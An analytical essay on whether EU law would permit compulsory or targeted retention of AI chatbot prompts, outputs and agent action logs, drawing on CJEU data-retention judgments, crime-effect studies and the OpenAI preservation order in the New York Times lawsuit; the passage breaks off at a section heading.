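Telecom retention has a much longer history, and its benefits are still disputed. Dupont and colleagues asked police and prosecutors how often metadata had been decisive, meaning the case would have collapsed without it. Respondents could not supply reliable statistics, and some said collecting them would be practically impossible because someone would have to review every investigation and trial.

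The estimates they did give depended heavily on the crime. Investigators of cybercrime and child sexual exploitation often estimated that metadata was decisive in more than three quarters of cases, while those investigating robbery or stolen vehicles gave lower figures. Metadata was rarely the only evidence in court, but it often gave investigators their first lead and could also clear a suspect. These are the impressions of people who use the data and mostly want to keep it, but their account is plausible. The CJEU reasoned similarly when it allowed blanket retention of IP addresses, and the same reasoning extends naturally to attacks carried out through an AI system.

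In *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (2023), the University of Hamburg economists Maennig and Wilhelm tried to measure the effect of retention laws on crime itself. They used figures from 147 regions in 12 European countries between 2000 and 2019. Countries introduced the laws at different times, and several later dropped them, so they compared the change in crime in regions that had just acquired a law with the change in regions that did not yet have one, allowing for income, unemployment, age, education and population density.

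Researchers found no significant effect on total recorded crime in the year a data retention law began. Crime was 8.3% lower than expected after two years and 9.7% lower after three. When countries abolished their laws, crime rose by 2% in the same year and then stayed about 4% higher.

A later version, the University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026), covers 11 EU countries. It found that property crime, which in this study includes fraud, fell by seven to eight percent two years after a retention law took effect, while violent crime did not change significantly. The police solved only slightly more cases. The paper attributes most of the fall to deterrence, and Maennig warns that the effect may fade as offenders adapt.

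The size of the effect is uncertain. In the 2023 version, a more common statistical method applied to the same data gave the opposite result, a small rise in crime. The authors have a good explanation: this method can give some regions' results a negative weight when laws start at different times. But their preferred estimate shrinks to 5.9% after three years if they leave out each region's long-term trend. They also calculated their margins of error as if regions were separate experiments, although the laws applied to whole countries. With only a dozen countries, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

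Opponents of retention cite other figures. Patrick Breyer, the campaigner and former member of the European Parliament who brought *Breyer v Germany*, summarises a study that found no EU country where blanket retention had a statistically significant effect on crime or the share of crimes solved. In Austria, that share rose from 44% in 2015 to 52.5% in 2018, after blanket retention had ended. The Hamburg study is stronger evidence, because a simple comparison over time like the Austrian one cannot separate the law's effect from that of other changes.

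Even if the Hamburg results are right, they give a government limited support, because the effect appeared in property crime. Much of that is ordinary theft, and the CJEU ranks fighting ordinary crime lowest in its hierarchy of aims. Deterrence works because people believe that someone may look at their records, and the same belief may stop a law-abiding person from asking an embarrassing question. A government that justified AI logs by their deterrent effect would therefore concede much of its opponents' argument about free expression. A fraudster could also avoid the log by running a freely downloadable model on a private computer.

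Nobody could yet produce even a disputed estimate of this kind for AI. Companies chose to publish some of the known cases, and journalists and politicians forced others into the open, but they include no count of the incidents that the logs failed to reveal. The most detailed cases concern internal tests. None is a prosecution that succeeded because a law had made an AI company keep a record it would otherwise have deleted.

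Providers could easily close some of this gap. They already serve some customers with 30-day logs and others with zero retention, so they could compare how much misuse they find in each group, allowing for the differences between banks and hospitals and other customers. They could also adapt the question that Dupont and colleagues put to the police by noting, for every investigation, how old the oldest useful record was and whether the case would have failed without it. The police could not answer that question for phone records after years of compulsory retention, partly because nobody had required them to record the answers.

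## Would a duty to keep every prompt and output be lawful?

Suppose the EU adopted a regulation that made every AI provider keep all prompts and outputs for six months so that the authorities could investigate serious misuse. The companies would hold the logs, and a judge would have to approve each request to open one. If the aim was to fight crime, this law would probably breach the Charter because it would cover everyone. But it would be easier to defend than the telecom judgments suggest, since the CJEU has allowed blanket storage of airline bookings for six months.

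The duty would change little for many conversations, because consumer chatbots already keep most chats for more than six months unless the user deletes them. It would mainly affect deleted and temporary chats, business traffic and customers with zero data retention. Much of the additional data retained would therefore come from conversations that someone had wanted deleted.

The logs would also be enormous. In mid-2025, consumers were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. If a tenth of those came from the EU, six months of logs would hold about 47 billion prompts from that service alone, plus the answers.

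### Legal basis, purpose and usefulness

Article 52(1) requires a legal basis for any limit on a Charter right, and the CJEU expects the law to set clear and precise rules. An EU regulation is a legal basis, but "serious misuse" is too vague, because it could mean planning a massacre or breaking a company's spam policy.

A legislature could solve this by naming the offences or setting a sentence threshold. In *Procura della Repubblica di Bolzano* (2024), the Court held that police may obtain retained phone data for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, according to the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe's response to the Commission's retention consultation (CCBE, 2025). A court must approve the request first and must be able to refuse it if the offence is manifestly not serious. The regulation would also have to specify which of the companies handling a prompt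 keeps the log.

The law would probably respect the essence of the right to privacy, because a judge would control access to each account. Fighting serious crime is also a legitimate aim.

But the choice of aim would restrict later uses of the log. In *A.G.* (2023), the CJEU held that authorities could not use data kept to fight serious crime to investigate corruption-related misconduct in office, because that aim is less important. A regulator might therefore be unable to use a log created for criminal investigations to find out why a model had given dangerous medical advice.

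Suitability is an easier test, which even the 2006 directive passed. Keeping logs for six months is also defensible. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite figures that member states supplied for a 2011 review of the directive, which suggested that about 90% of the data was no more than six months old when police first asked for it, and about 70% no more than three months old. AI incidents may take longer to surface. Anthropic found one of its test incidents about seven months after it happened, by which time records kept for only six months might have been deleted. But a law can be suitable without catching every case.

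### Where the law fails

The law would be most likely to fail the strict necessity test. Suppose 100 million people in the EU use AI services and the authorities open the logs of 50,000 accounts a year. Companies would store the conversations of the other 99.95% of users without any evidence connecting those people with a crime. The government could truthfully say that nobody knows in advance which accounts will matter. Ireland made much the same point about phone records in *Garda Síochána*, and the Court still required an objective link between the data and the aim of retaining it.

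The comparison with *SpaceNet* is worse for the government. Germany's law failed even though it required keeping only metadata, for at most ten weeks, whereas this law would require keeping content for six months.

Many governments would rather keep broad retention and vary the period by type of data, with strict rules on access. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, some members of the Commission's expert group also suggested targeting access instead of storage. The Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, objects that this contradicts the case law, because safeguards on access cannot make up for missing limits on storage. Eurojust has also pointed out that a general limit, such as a shorter retention period, does not count as targeting in the CJEU's sense. Under current case law, the critics are right. Cutting the AI log's retention period from six months to one would make it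 less intrusive, but the log would still cover everyone.

The law's failure to exempt lawyers, doctors and journalists is a separate fault. In an example from CCBE, a person who fears prosecution calls a lawyer several times in one day, and the lawyer concludes that the client committed no crime. Investigators later obtain the phone records and suggest that the calls show a guilty conscience. People who hear of such a case may hesitate to seek advice.

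An AI log could let investigators read the advice itself, as well as infer that someone had sought it. A lawyer might paste a client's statement into a chatbot to summarise it, and a doctor might do the same with a patient's notes. CCBE argues that the authorities should never have access to privileged communications covered by the right to a fair trial, because that right is absolute. This may go too far, because in *Michaud v France*, which CCBE cites, the ECtHR considered lawyers' confidentiality under the right to private life. That right protects lawyers' confidentiality more strongly than other people's but allows justified limits.

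An exception for lawyers and their clients would be hard to apply. A provider could exempt a law firm's business account, much as a phone company can exempt a telephone number. But a lawyer using a personal account looks like any other user, and so does a client who describes the case to a chatbot before calling a lawyer. The provider would have to analyse what everyone wrote to find those conversations. Even a workable exception would not make the duty lawful, because everyone else's conversations would still be logged.

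The last step is to weigh the harm against the benefit. A government could invoke its duty to protect people's lives, which the CJEU accepts in principle. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that one academic thinks abandoning data retention altogether could breach this duty, while others reply that legislatures have wide discretion and that there is little evidence that retention works. In either case, a duty to protect people does not imply a duty to store everyone's conversations, and the Court rejected the same kind of argument in *Garda Síochána*.

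### Airline passengers and chatbot users

The best precedent for the law is *Ligue des droits humains*, the 2022 judgment on airline bookings. Under the directive in that case, airlines send booking data to a national unit, which checks passengers before they arrive or depart. The unit can check the data again later, for example when police send a request. The directive allowed the unit to keep the data for five years.

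In *Case C-817/19*, the CJEU accepted keeping all passengers' data for the first six months. The operative part of the judgment rules out a general five-year retention period for people about whom neither the advance check, nor any check in the first six months, nor anything else has revealed objective material showing a risk of terrorism or serious crime. The reasoning depends on how the authorities use the data. For a few months, further checks may identify a dangerous passenger whom nobody suspected at the airport. Once the checks have found nothing about a passenger, the authorities have no objective reason to connect that person with a crime.

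*A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, describes this as a cut from five years to six months in ordinary cases. It adds that an independent body must find objective evidence giving rise to a reasonable suspicion before the authorities may process the data again after the journey. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* is much more critical of the result, but gives the same account of the six-month rule.

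A government could apply this reasoning to AI. Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, as in the espionage campaign Anthropic described, so investigators may need a few months of history to recognise it. After that, the provider could delete every conversation that had raised no concern. The government could also point out that the Court allowed passengers' data to be stored for six months without any suspicion against them, so the Charter does not forbid every blanket record made to fight serious crime.

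However, the Court was much stricter about journeys inside the EU. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a country may not have the data of all passengers on flights within the EU transferred and processed unless it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. The same limit applies to other transport within the EU, such as trains and buses. A chatbot conversation has more in common with these everyday journeys than with a flight from another continent. A state that may not routinely record every train passenger within the EU will therefore struggle to justify recording every chatbot user.

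Prompts also differ from bookings because they can contain anything, while a booking has a fixed set of fields, such as a name, an itinerary and a means of payment.

The six-month rule poses another problem for an AI log because it depends on someone checking the data. The government could not use continuing checks to justify the period if providers merely stored prompts in case the police asked for them. Screening every conversation for the authorities would strengthen the justification, but it would raise the objection about general access to content. The airline judgment therefore gives more support to a short period in which a company looks for specified signs of misuse than to an archive that nobody reads for six months.

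### Could national security justify it?

National security is the only aim for which the CJEU accepts blanket retention of traffic and location data. In *La Quadrature du Net I*, the Court held that a sufficiently serious threat can itself connect everyone's data to that aim, even though most customers have nothing to do with the threat. A government that could prove such a threat would therefore establish the connection whose absence defeats the law when its aim is fighting crime.

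Catastrophic AI misuse could certainly be serious enough to threaten national security. A biological attack, or a cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a country, would fit the Court's definition of such a threat, whether or not the attackers had used AI. It is harder to show that the threat is genuine and present, or at least foreseeable. A laboratory test in which a model gives useful advice about a pathogen shows what an attacker might be able to do, but not that anyone is trying to do it. Intelligence that a particular group was using chatbots to prepare an attack would be much better evidence.

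The espionage campaign using Claude falls in between. Because it happened, a government might reasonably call another such campaign foreseeable. But the government would have to explain why it needed records of every AI user when the provider had found the operators without such a law and could preserve their accounts.

A proven threat would probably justify a temporary order to keep metadata about AI use, such as accounts, times and IP addresses. Extending the order to prompts and outputs would go beyond anything the CJEU has approved, and if such a log breached the essence of the right to privacy, no threat could justify it. As written, the six-month law would also fall outside the exception, because it is permanent and does not depend on evidence of a threat.

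A government might want to search the log automatically instead of waiting for a suspect. For phone and location data, the Court allows this only during such a threat and under conditions that Mildebrath and González Vidal list. The analysis must be temporary, the authorities must publish general information about it, and someone must review every positive result individually. The criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and the authorities must set them in advance, which excludes self-learning models. A misuse classifier might qualify if the company froze it after training, but not if it kept adjusting itself to new traffic.

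France shows how long a temporary exception can last, having affirmed such a threat continuously since 1994. Its highest administrative and criminal courts have both accepted broad retention on this basis. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the scholar L. M. Landerer, who thinks that France is "creatively exploiting" the exception and has turned it into the rule. The French courts can reply that the Court of Justice allows renewals and that terrorism continues. But the Court also said in *La Quadrature du Net I* that such retention must not become systematic, and it is difficult to describe retention as anything else when the threat used to justify it has been affirmed for more than thirty years.

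The French system also appears to let investigators of serious crime freeze and obtain data that companies first stored for national security. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's hierarchy of aims, and a French Senate committee noted the legal uncertainty in 2023. An order to log AI prompts and outputs could develop similarly. A government might introduce it after one attempted attack, renew it as new models brought new dangers, and then let ordinary detectives use the archive.

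### What happened when a court ordered OpenAI to keep everything

The preservation order in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI is the nearest real example of such a duty. The judge who issued it did not have to apply anything like Article 52(1).

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the newspapers' request for "wholesale preservation" of ChatGPT's output logs and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats of users who had requested deletion. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, directed OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. She changed her decision because OpenAI had not said that it would keep the data without an order and the newspapers had suggested that the volume of deleted chats was significant.

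OpenAI (2025) objected that the order was disproportionate. It argued that people used ChatGPT to draft wedding vows, plan household budgets and learn about a relative's illness, and that the newspapers had no evidence that people who deleted chats were hiding copies of articles. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright. The CJEU would require more than an inference about some users before allowing a state to store everyone's deleted conversations.

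The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention. Individuals who deleted their chats therefore had less protection than large companies with Enterprise or zero data retention contracts.

European users had no exemption before the duty to store new data ended in September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), an agreement the judge approved in October, then also released OpenAI from keeping European users' stored logs. But OpenAI must still save logs from accounts linked to roughly 90 listed web domains, most of them news sites, "irrespective of originating location". The list includes Spanish and British addresses, so some European users may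 still be affected.

How much OpenAI kept is disputed. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of newspapers and other publishers, accuse the company of continuing to delete logs after the order. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million chats selected as evidence because those chats no longer existed. OpenAI told users in 2025 that it was storing the covered data in a separate, secure system, and the October agreement refers to data tables it had created in response to the order. OpenAI evidently preserved some data, but these documents do not establish whether it preserved all the data the order covered.

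### How many conversations did the newspapers get?

The preservation order required OpenAI only to store chats. Separate orders dealt with handing them over, and accounts of the case sometimes confuse the numbers.

| Conversations | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | The newspapers' first demand, in May 2025, according to OpenAI |
| 120 million | A sample the newspapers requested, covering December 2022 to November 2024 |
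| 20 million | The smaller sample that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in November 2025 |
| 88 million | Further chats that she ordered it to produce in March 2026 |
| 108 million | The total of the last two orders |

The largest figure comes from OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and the next two come from the newspapers' motion. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) and Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) both report the order for 88 million. This matches the combined size of the two existing datasets that the News Plaintiffs describe, one of 78 million chats and one of 10 million. The total of 108 million already includes the first 20 million conversations, although Christakis writes of "a further 108 million" "in all". The number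 of different conversations could be slightly lower, since OpenAI told the court that the existing datasets came from the same pool as the sample.

The newspapers seem to have received little or nothing that existed only because of the preservation order. The 20 million chats date from before December 2024, and OpenAI had compiled the set of 78 million by June 2023. Wang's *Order* on the 20 million describes them as "retained" logs. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was not giving the specially preserved data to anyone "at this time". The preservation order overrode the deletion choices of users around the world for more than four months, but as far as the public record shows, the evidence came from logs OpenAI had kept for its own reasons.

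Wang considered privacy when she ordered production. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards she relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting use of the material. Stein affirmed her decision in January 2026. According to the News Plaintiffs, he observed that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose "the least burdensome discovery possible". EU law comes close to requiring that, because a measure fails the strict necessity test if a less intrusive one would achieve the aim.

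Removing the identifying details was difficult. In December 2025, OpenAI supplied the sample with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the parties' deadline for gathering evidence. A European legislature that promised to anonymise a compulsory log would face the same choice between hiding people's secrets and keeping the text useful.

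OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) shows that Wang also ordered the company to give the same 20 million chats to the plaintiffs in a related class action. A compulsory six-month log in Europe would give litigants a much larger archive to request. The CJEU's rules would stop European authorities from using it for lesser aims. But they might not stop an American judge from ordering an American company to produce it, especially as Wang had already told OpenAI to keep data that foreign privacy laws might require it to delete.

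## Would a targeted duty be lawful?

A blanket log of prompts would probably be unlawful because it would cover everyone, so a legislature might instead specify in advance whose AI use companies must record. The CJEU accepts targeted retention of phone records if the criteria are objective and non-discriminatory and the duty is limited in time. An AI law could meet those conditions. The main dangers are that the systems it covers become so popular that it applies to nearly everyone, or that companies have to check every conversation to find the ones to keep.

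### What the Court accepts as targeting

In *Garda Síochána*, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that lawful targets could include people under investigation and areas with high crime rates. A state may also target people who are not suspects if their data is likely to reveal at least an indirect link with serious crime or to help fight it in some other way. The authorities must revise the list of targeted areas when circumstances change, and may extend the retention period only if retention is still necessary.

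Paragraph 83 is the most useful part of the judgment for AI. In it, the Court allowed for criteria other than person and place but left legislatures to find them. Such criteria must keep the measure as narrow as strictly necessary and establish at least an indirect link between the people recorded and serious crime.

These judgments concern traffic and location data. The legal scholar Robinson (2023) reads them as ruling out advance retention of content for any aim, even national security. That may go slightly too far, because the Court was reviewing laws about metadata. Even so, a government could cite the judgments more easily to support a targeted duty to keep AI metadata than a duty to keep prompts.

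### How Belgium and Denmark did it

Belgium was one of the first countries to turn the Court's guidance into law. An act of July 2022 makes companies keep traffic and location data for up to 12 months when a communication starts or ends in a designated zone. Robinson describes several kinds of zone, including ports, stations, prisons, motorways, public car parks, the Royal Palace and the premises of international institutions such as NATO. An area can also qualify because of its crime rate or because its official terrorist threat level is at least three on a four-point scale.

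The crime-rate rule has the widest effect. Companies keep data for six months if an area has three or four listed offences per 1,000 inhabitants on a three-year average, for nine months if it has five or six, and for 12 months if it has seven or more. According to Breyer's calculations, which Robinson cites, the national average was 11. Every judicial province reached seven except Eupen, which at 5.5 still qualified for nine months. The lowest threshold is little more than a quarter of the national average, although the rule was supposed to pick out places with a lot of serious crime.

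The Belgian government accepted in its draft that targeted retention could cover the whole country if the statistics led to that result, as Breyer reported at the time.

The law also requires a company that can tell only that a device is in Belgium to keep the data for the whole country if it can. EDRi pointed out that messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal cannot target users by area and would probably keep data from all over Belgium. Many AI companies would have the same difficulty, since an IP address usually gives only a rough location.

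Robinson thinks a system with near-total coverage can be called targeted only "with a heavy dose of sophistry". In Belgium's defence, the CJEU had suggested average crime rates as a criterion, and the Belgian law requires an official evaluation to report what percentage of the territory it covers. The Belgian Constitutional Court upheld the geographic rules in 2024. Berthélémy and Lund regret that the Belgian case now before the CJEU concerns other parts of the law, so the judges will not examine the geographic zones.

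Critics make the same complaint about Denmark. Mildebrath and González Vidal quote EDRi's view that both countries have adopted "general and indiscriminate data retention in disguise". Denmark also requires blanket retention on national security grounds, which Berthélémy and Lund consider permanent in practice. While that requirement remains in force, companies store everyone's data even when the targeted rules don't require it.

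An AI law could avoid Belgium's result by capping the share of users it may cover. If the criteria covered more than, say, 2% of a provider's users, the legislature would have to tighten them. The CJEU has not required a cap, but one would help judges see whether the exception had become the rule.

### Why governments dislike targeting

In a 2025 survey by the Council Presidency, member states objected that targeting could weaken investigations, cause technical problems and raise constitutional issues.

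Member states' comments on effectiveness mostly concern geography. Bulgaria told the Council of the EU that criminals could make their calls outside the covered areas, or register phone numbers in the names of people not covered by the retention duty. Germany had argued in 2021 that serious offences often happen in private settings and that the most important calls often take place elsewhere. According to Robinson, the Netherlands thought targeting would most likely not work for cybercrime, but wanted to see how the Belgian scheme performed.

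The CJEU replies that a prosecution generally depends on all the available means of investigation, and that states may combine targeted retention with the retention of everyone's IP addresses and identity data. About 20 member states had described their practical difficulties to the court in the most important retention cases, a French Senate committee noted in 2023. The court's reply is fairly convincing for a street robbery, where police may also have witnesses and camera footage, but less so for an offence committed entirely online.

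The Dutch objection would apply to most misuse of AI. Someone in Ghent can use a chatbot to plan an attack on a hospital in Lisbon, so retaining logs by area would make little sense. Targeting by model would be harder to evade, because an attacker who needs a particular model's abilities has to use that model. Attackers could still switch to a freely downloadable model if it were good enough.

The technical objection to targeting is also weaker for AI. Bulgaria explained that each phone company's masts cover different areas, which do not follow predefined boundaries, and that companies look up a mast's location only when an authority asks. The Court has held that such difficulties do not justify blanket retention. An AI company, by contrast, normally knows which model answered each request and which tools an agent used, because it needs this information to run the service and bill customers.

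The constitutional objection is partly about equal treatment. Some governments warned in 2021 that targeting could stigmatise people or discriminate against them. The CJEU answered that the average rate of serious crime is unrelated to any potentially discriminatory factor. This seems too optimistic, because recorded crime depends partly on where the police look for it, and EDRi has questioned the accuracy of the database behind the Belgian figures. A law that targeted particular AI models would at least not treat people differently because of their neighbourhood.

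### What could an AI law target?

The table compares five ways of selecting AI logs with the measures that the CJEU has considered for phone and internet data.

| Basis for keeping a log | Whose use the company records | Closest telecom measure |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Someone under investigation | Targeted retention by person |
| System | Everyone who uses a listed high-risk model | Retention at airports and stations |
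| Function | Everyone whose agent takes certain actions in outside systems | None, but paragraph 83 allows other objective criteria |
| Trigger | Anyone whose conversation a check or a report flags | Automated analysis of everyone's data |
| Preservation order | People connected with a specified incident | Expedited retention |

### People under investigation

A law could let a judge order a provider to keep a log of all activity on a suspect's account over the next three months. This is the easiest option to defend. It fits the Court's examples of targeting, and although the log would include content, European judges already authorise phone taps on suspects.

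The law could also cover everyone with a conviction for serious crime and a high risk of reoffending, as the CJEU allows for phone metadata. But AI companies often know a user only by an email address. The state would have to send the companies a list of convicted people to compare with their accounts, which would reveal those people's criminal records. Individual orders avoid most of this problem.

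A judge would also have to send the order to the right company. If the suspect uses a bank's assistant, the bank may be the only company able to identify their conversations.

### Models with dangerous abilities

A government could compare a model with dangerous biological or cyber abilities to an airport. The CJEU lets states require that metadata be kept for everyone who uses a phone in an airport, although almost none of them are criminals, because such places are particularly vulnerable to serious crime. The comparison is easier to support for cyberattacks, since the espionage campaign that used Claude is a real example. For biological weapons, the government would probably have to rely more on tests of what a model can do.

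But people spend only a few hours in an airport, while some use the same model every day for work, health questions and family problems. The most capable models are also often general-purpose products. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, for example, covers Fable 5.2, and a law with the same scope would require providers to record a great deal of ordinary work.

The scope could also grow as models improve. Suppose a law covers every model that passes a test of hacking skill. At first, only one model passes, and it is restricted to 20,000 approved users. Two years later, the free version of every major chatbot passes, and the law covers much of the population although nobody has amended it. The result would be much like Belgium's crime-rate rule.

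A legislature could reduce this risk by listing only special versions with fewer safeguards, such as Google's restricted Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Such a model should have relatively few customers, and they can use an ordinary version for other work. The duty would need a fixed period and a regular review of the list, as authorities must update a list of high-crime areas. Even then, logging metadata and the model's actions would be easier to justify than logging full prompts.

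### What agents do in outside systems

Another law might require a record whenever an AI agent logs in to, changes or runs code on a computer system that its user does not control. The record would contain the time, the model version, the outside system and the action, with a pseudonym in place of the user's name. These records would have a fairly direct link with crime, because breaking into a computer system is an offence. People who only chat with a model would not appear in the log.

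If the law defined an outside system to include every mailbox and website, the log would show whom people wrote to, which clinics they contacted and what they bought. For email, this would be close to the blanket retention of traffic data that the Court has rejected. A safer law would list a few risky actions, such as scanning a network for weaknesses, trying someone else's password, installing software on a remote machine or publishing code in a public registry.

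The provider cannot always tell who controls a system. When the furniture shop's agent updates the shop's website, for instance, it may be changing files on a hosting company's server. The law could let businesses register their own systems in advance, so that an agent's routine work on them did not create a compulsory record. Security engineers who test other companies' networks with permission would still appear in the log.

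A function log could also have a purpose unrelated to crime, such as finding out why an agent misbehaved. The CJEU has not said how important that aim is. But the company could often leave out the user's identity, which would make the interference much less serious.

### Conversations that a check has flagged

A trigger-based law might let a company delete ordinary conversations after 30 days but require it to keep a conversation for two years if an automated check found signs of an attack. The company would keep relatively few conversations for the longer period, each for a specific reason. But software would have to examine everyone's conversations to find the ones to keep.

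The CJEU considered similar screening in paragraphs 172 to 182 of *La Quadrature du Net I*. French law allowed the authorities to make telecom companies run software over everyone's traffic and location data to look for connections that might reveal a terrorist threat. The Court treated this as a search of all users' data, using criteria set by the authorities. It considered the search a particularly serious interference, whether or not the authorities later collected more data about the people the search identified.

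The ruling, quoted in a legal assessment for the German Bundestag (2021), limits this analysis to serious threats to national security and requires staff to check every match. Mildebrath and González Vidal add that the criteria must not rest solely on sensitive data and that the authorities must re-examine them regularly. A check for extremism based only on a user's religious language would therefore be unlawful, even during a real terrorist threat.

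Human review protects people from automated mistakes, but it also intrudes on their privacy. Suppose people in the EU send a chatbot 1.8 billion messages a week and the check flags one in 100,000. Staff would have to review 18,000 messages, along with enough of each conversation to understand them. At five minutes per message, this would take 1,500 hours a week, or about 40 full-time jobs. A large company could afford that, but its staff would read the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

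A law requiring AI companies to screen all users for signs of serious crime would probably fail this test. It would go further than the French law because the software would read content, and fighting serious crime is a less important aim than protecting national security. If a chatbot that saves conversations counts as a hosting service, the EU's Digital Services Act would also prevent a member state from imposing a general duty to monitor those conversations.

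The government's best counterexample is the CJEU's judgment on airline passenger data, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). It allows passengers' data to be kept beyond six months only if there are objective signs of a risk, which is much like trigger-based retention. But a general chatbot has neither the fixed data fields of an airline booking nor a link to particular crimes.

### What if the company already screens conversations?

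The large AI companies already check conversations for misuse without a law requiring them to. A legislature could leave those checks alone and decide only how long companies must keep the conversations they flag.

The government could then argue that paragraphs 172 to 182 do not apply. The company chose to screen its users and set the criteria, and it must justify both under the GDPR. The law would affect only the flagged conversations, many of which the company would have kept for some time anyway. A one-year minimum might make little difference at Anthropic, which keeps flagged text for up to two years, but it would matter more at Google Cloud, whose limit is 90 days.

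This argument holds as long as the company remains free to stop screening. If switching off its classifier would break the law, the state is in effect requiring the search, and the French precedent becomes hard to avoid. If the company may switch it off, the law might lead some companies to screen less, because a company that looks for misuse must store and protect sensitive conversations for a year, while a competitor that does not look has no such duty.

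The legislature would also have to decide who defines what gets flagged. A law that simply required companies to keep whatever they flagged would leave the definition to them, an approach Advocate General Szpunar criticised in the Belgian case pending at the CJEU. But if the legislature specified exactly what the software must look for, it would be setting the criteria for a search of everyone's conversations.

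As a compromise, a law could define which flagged offences lead to longer storage and how long it lasts, while leaving companies free to decide whether and how to search. It could require a member of staff to confirm each flag before the longer period began, and let users contest the flag. The CJEU has not ruled on such an arrangement. The arrangement seems defensible for metadata and perhaps for the flagged conversations, because the state would neither order the search nor require anyone to keep unflagged data. A law that only set a maximum storage period would be easier to justify, since it would reduce storage.

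Some triggers need no automated screening. A hospital might tell a provider that one of the provider's AI agents had entered the hospital's server at 14:02, or a user might report a dangerous answer. The law could make the provider keep the logs connected with that report for six months. In the hospital's case, the provider would have to search its action records to find the right session, but it would not need to read other users' prompts. The provider would also need to be able to reject malicious reports, because a stalker could otherwise extend the storage of a victim's conversations by complaining about them.

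### Preservation orders

A preservation order starts from an incident, so the legislature does not have to predict which people or models will cause trouble. The CJEU allows such orders only when a serious crime or threat to national security has been established or is reasonably suspected. They can cover data that companies hold for business reasons as well as data they keep under a retention law.

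The Court lets an order cover everyone in the area where a crime took place. For a break-in by an AI agent, the closest equivalent to that area is the victim's server. Before they knew which account was responsible, police could ask a developer to freeze all agent sessions that contacted the server on 12 November. An order to freeze every conversation that mentioned the hospital would be much harder to defend, since it would include patients asking about visiting hours.

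The CJEU has approved freezing only data that a company already has, and only where objective factors suggest the data could shed light on a crime. The American order against OpenAI went much further, because it covered conversations that users had not yet written.

According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, a freeze can last 30 days in Slovenia (extendable once to 60), 90 days in Poland and 12 months in Austria. Germany has no specific freezing procedure, but its government has proposed one that would allow freezes of up to three months.

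### Orders under the e-Evidence Regulation

Under the e-Evidence Regulation, a French prosecutor investigating a cyberattack can send an order to an AI company's Irish establishment without first asking the Irish police for help. Denmark does not take part in the regulation.

A judge, a court or a public prosecutor may issue a *European Preservation Order*. Other investigating authorities, such as the police, may do so if national law gives them that power, but a judge, court or prosecutor must normally approve the order first. The provider must keep the data for 60 days, and the issuing authority may extend this by 30 days. If the authority confirms during that time that it has asked for the data to be handed over, the provider must keep it for as long as necessary to do so.

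Obtaining the content of conversations is harder than having it preserved. A judge or court must issue or approve the request, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. When a provider processes data for a business customer, the authorities must normally send the request to the customer. They may go directly to the provider if they cannot identify the customer or if contacting it could harm the investigation.

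The regulation covers electronic communications services, domain name services, and online services that let users communicate with each other or have storage as a defining component. A messaging app that includes an assistant therefore probably qualifies, and an API that stores customers' files and conversations might. For services the regulation does not cover, such as an API that stores nothing, investigators would have to rely on national powers and older forms of cross-border cooperation.

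The regulation allows preservation orders for any criminal offence if the authority could have issued one in a similar domestic case. But the CJEU has held that only serious crime and national security justify freezing traffic and location data. National courts may therefore have to refuse some orders that the regulation appears to permit.

### When there is nothing left to freeze

Governments doubt that preservation orders can replace retention. Czechia told the Council that these orders work best when police discover a crime soon after it happens and know which data to request, and that some companies cannot act quickly enough. Bulgaria pointed out that an order achieves nothing if no company had a reason to keep the data. The Commission's expert group considered retention rules necessary for the e-Evidence system to work well. EDRi, however, thinks the new orders are enough when combined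 with the data that companies already keep for business.

For AI, EDRi's position depends on companies continuing to keep logs voluntarily. Under their current policies, there would usually be some logs to freeze if an order came early. But a strict zero-retention contract may leave almost none, and other companies could shorten their retention periods if customers asked.

A government might try to solve this by making every provider keep all conversations for a week, to give police time to send an order. That would probably still be unlawful, because the German law in *SpaceNet* was unlawful despite its short retention periods, and even a week of conversations with a chatbot can reveal a great deal about someone's private life.

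A legislature could instead combine preservation orders with a narrow logging duty, for example by requiring providers to keep, for 90 days, records of a few risky actions by agents. Investigators could then have those records preserved after a break-in, and providers would not have to keep everyone's conversations.

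## Can separating or encrypting the data make broad logging lawful?

A targeted duty reduces the number of people whose data a company must keep. A government could instead require companies to keep everyone's data and try to limit what anyone can learn from it. The CJEU gave this approach some support in *La Quadrature du Net II* in April 2024, and Advocate General Szpunar wants to take it much further.

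### How France identified file sharers

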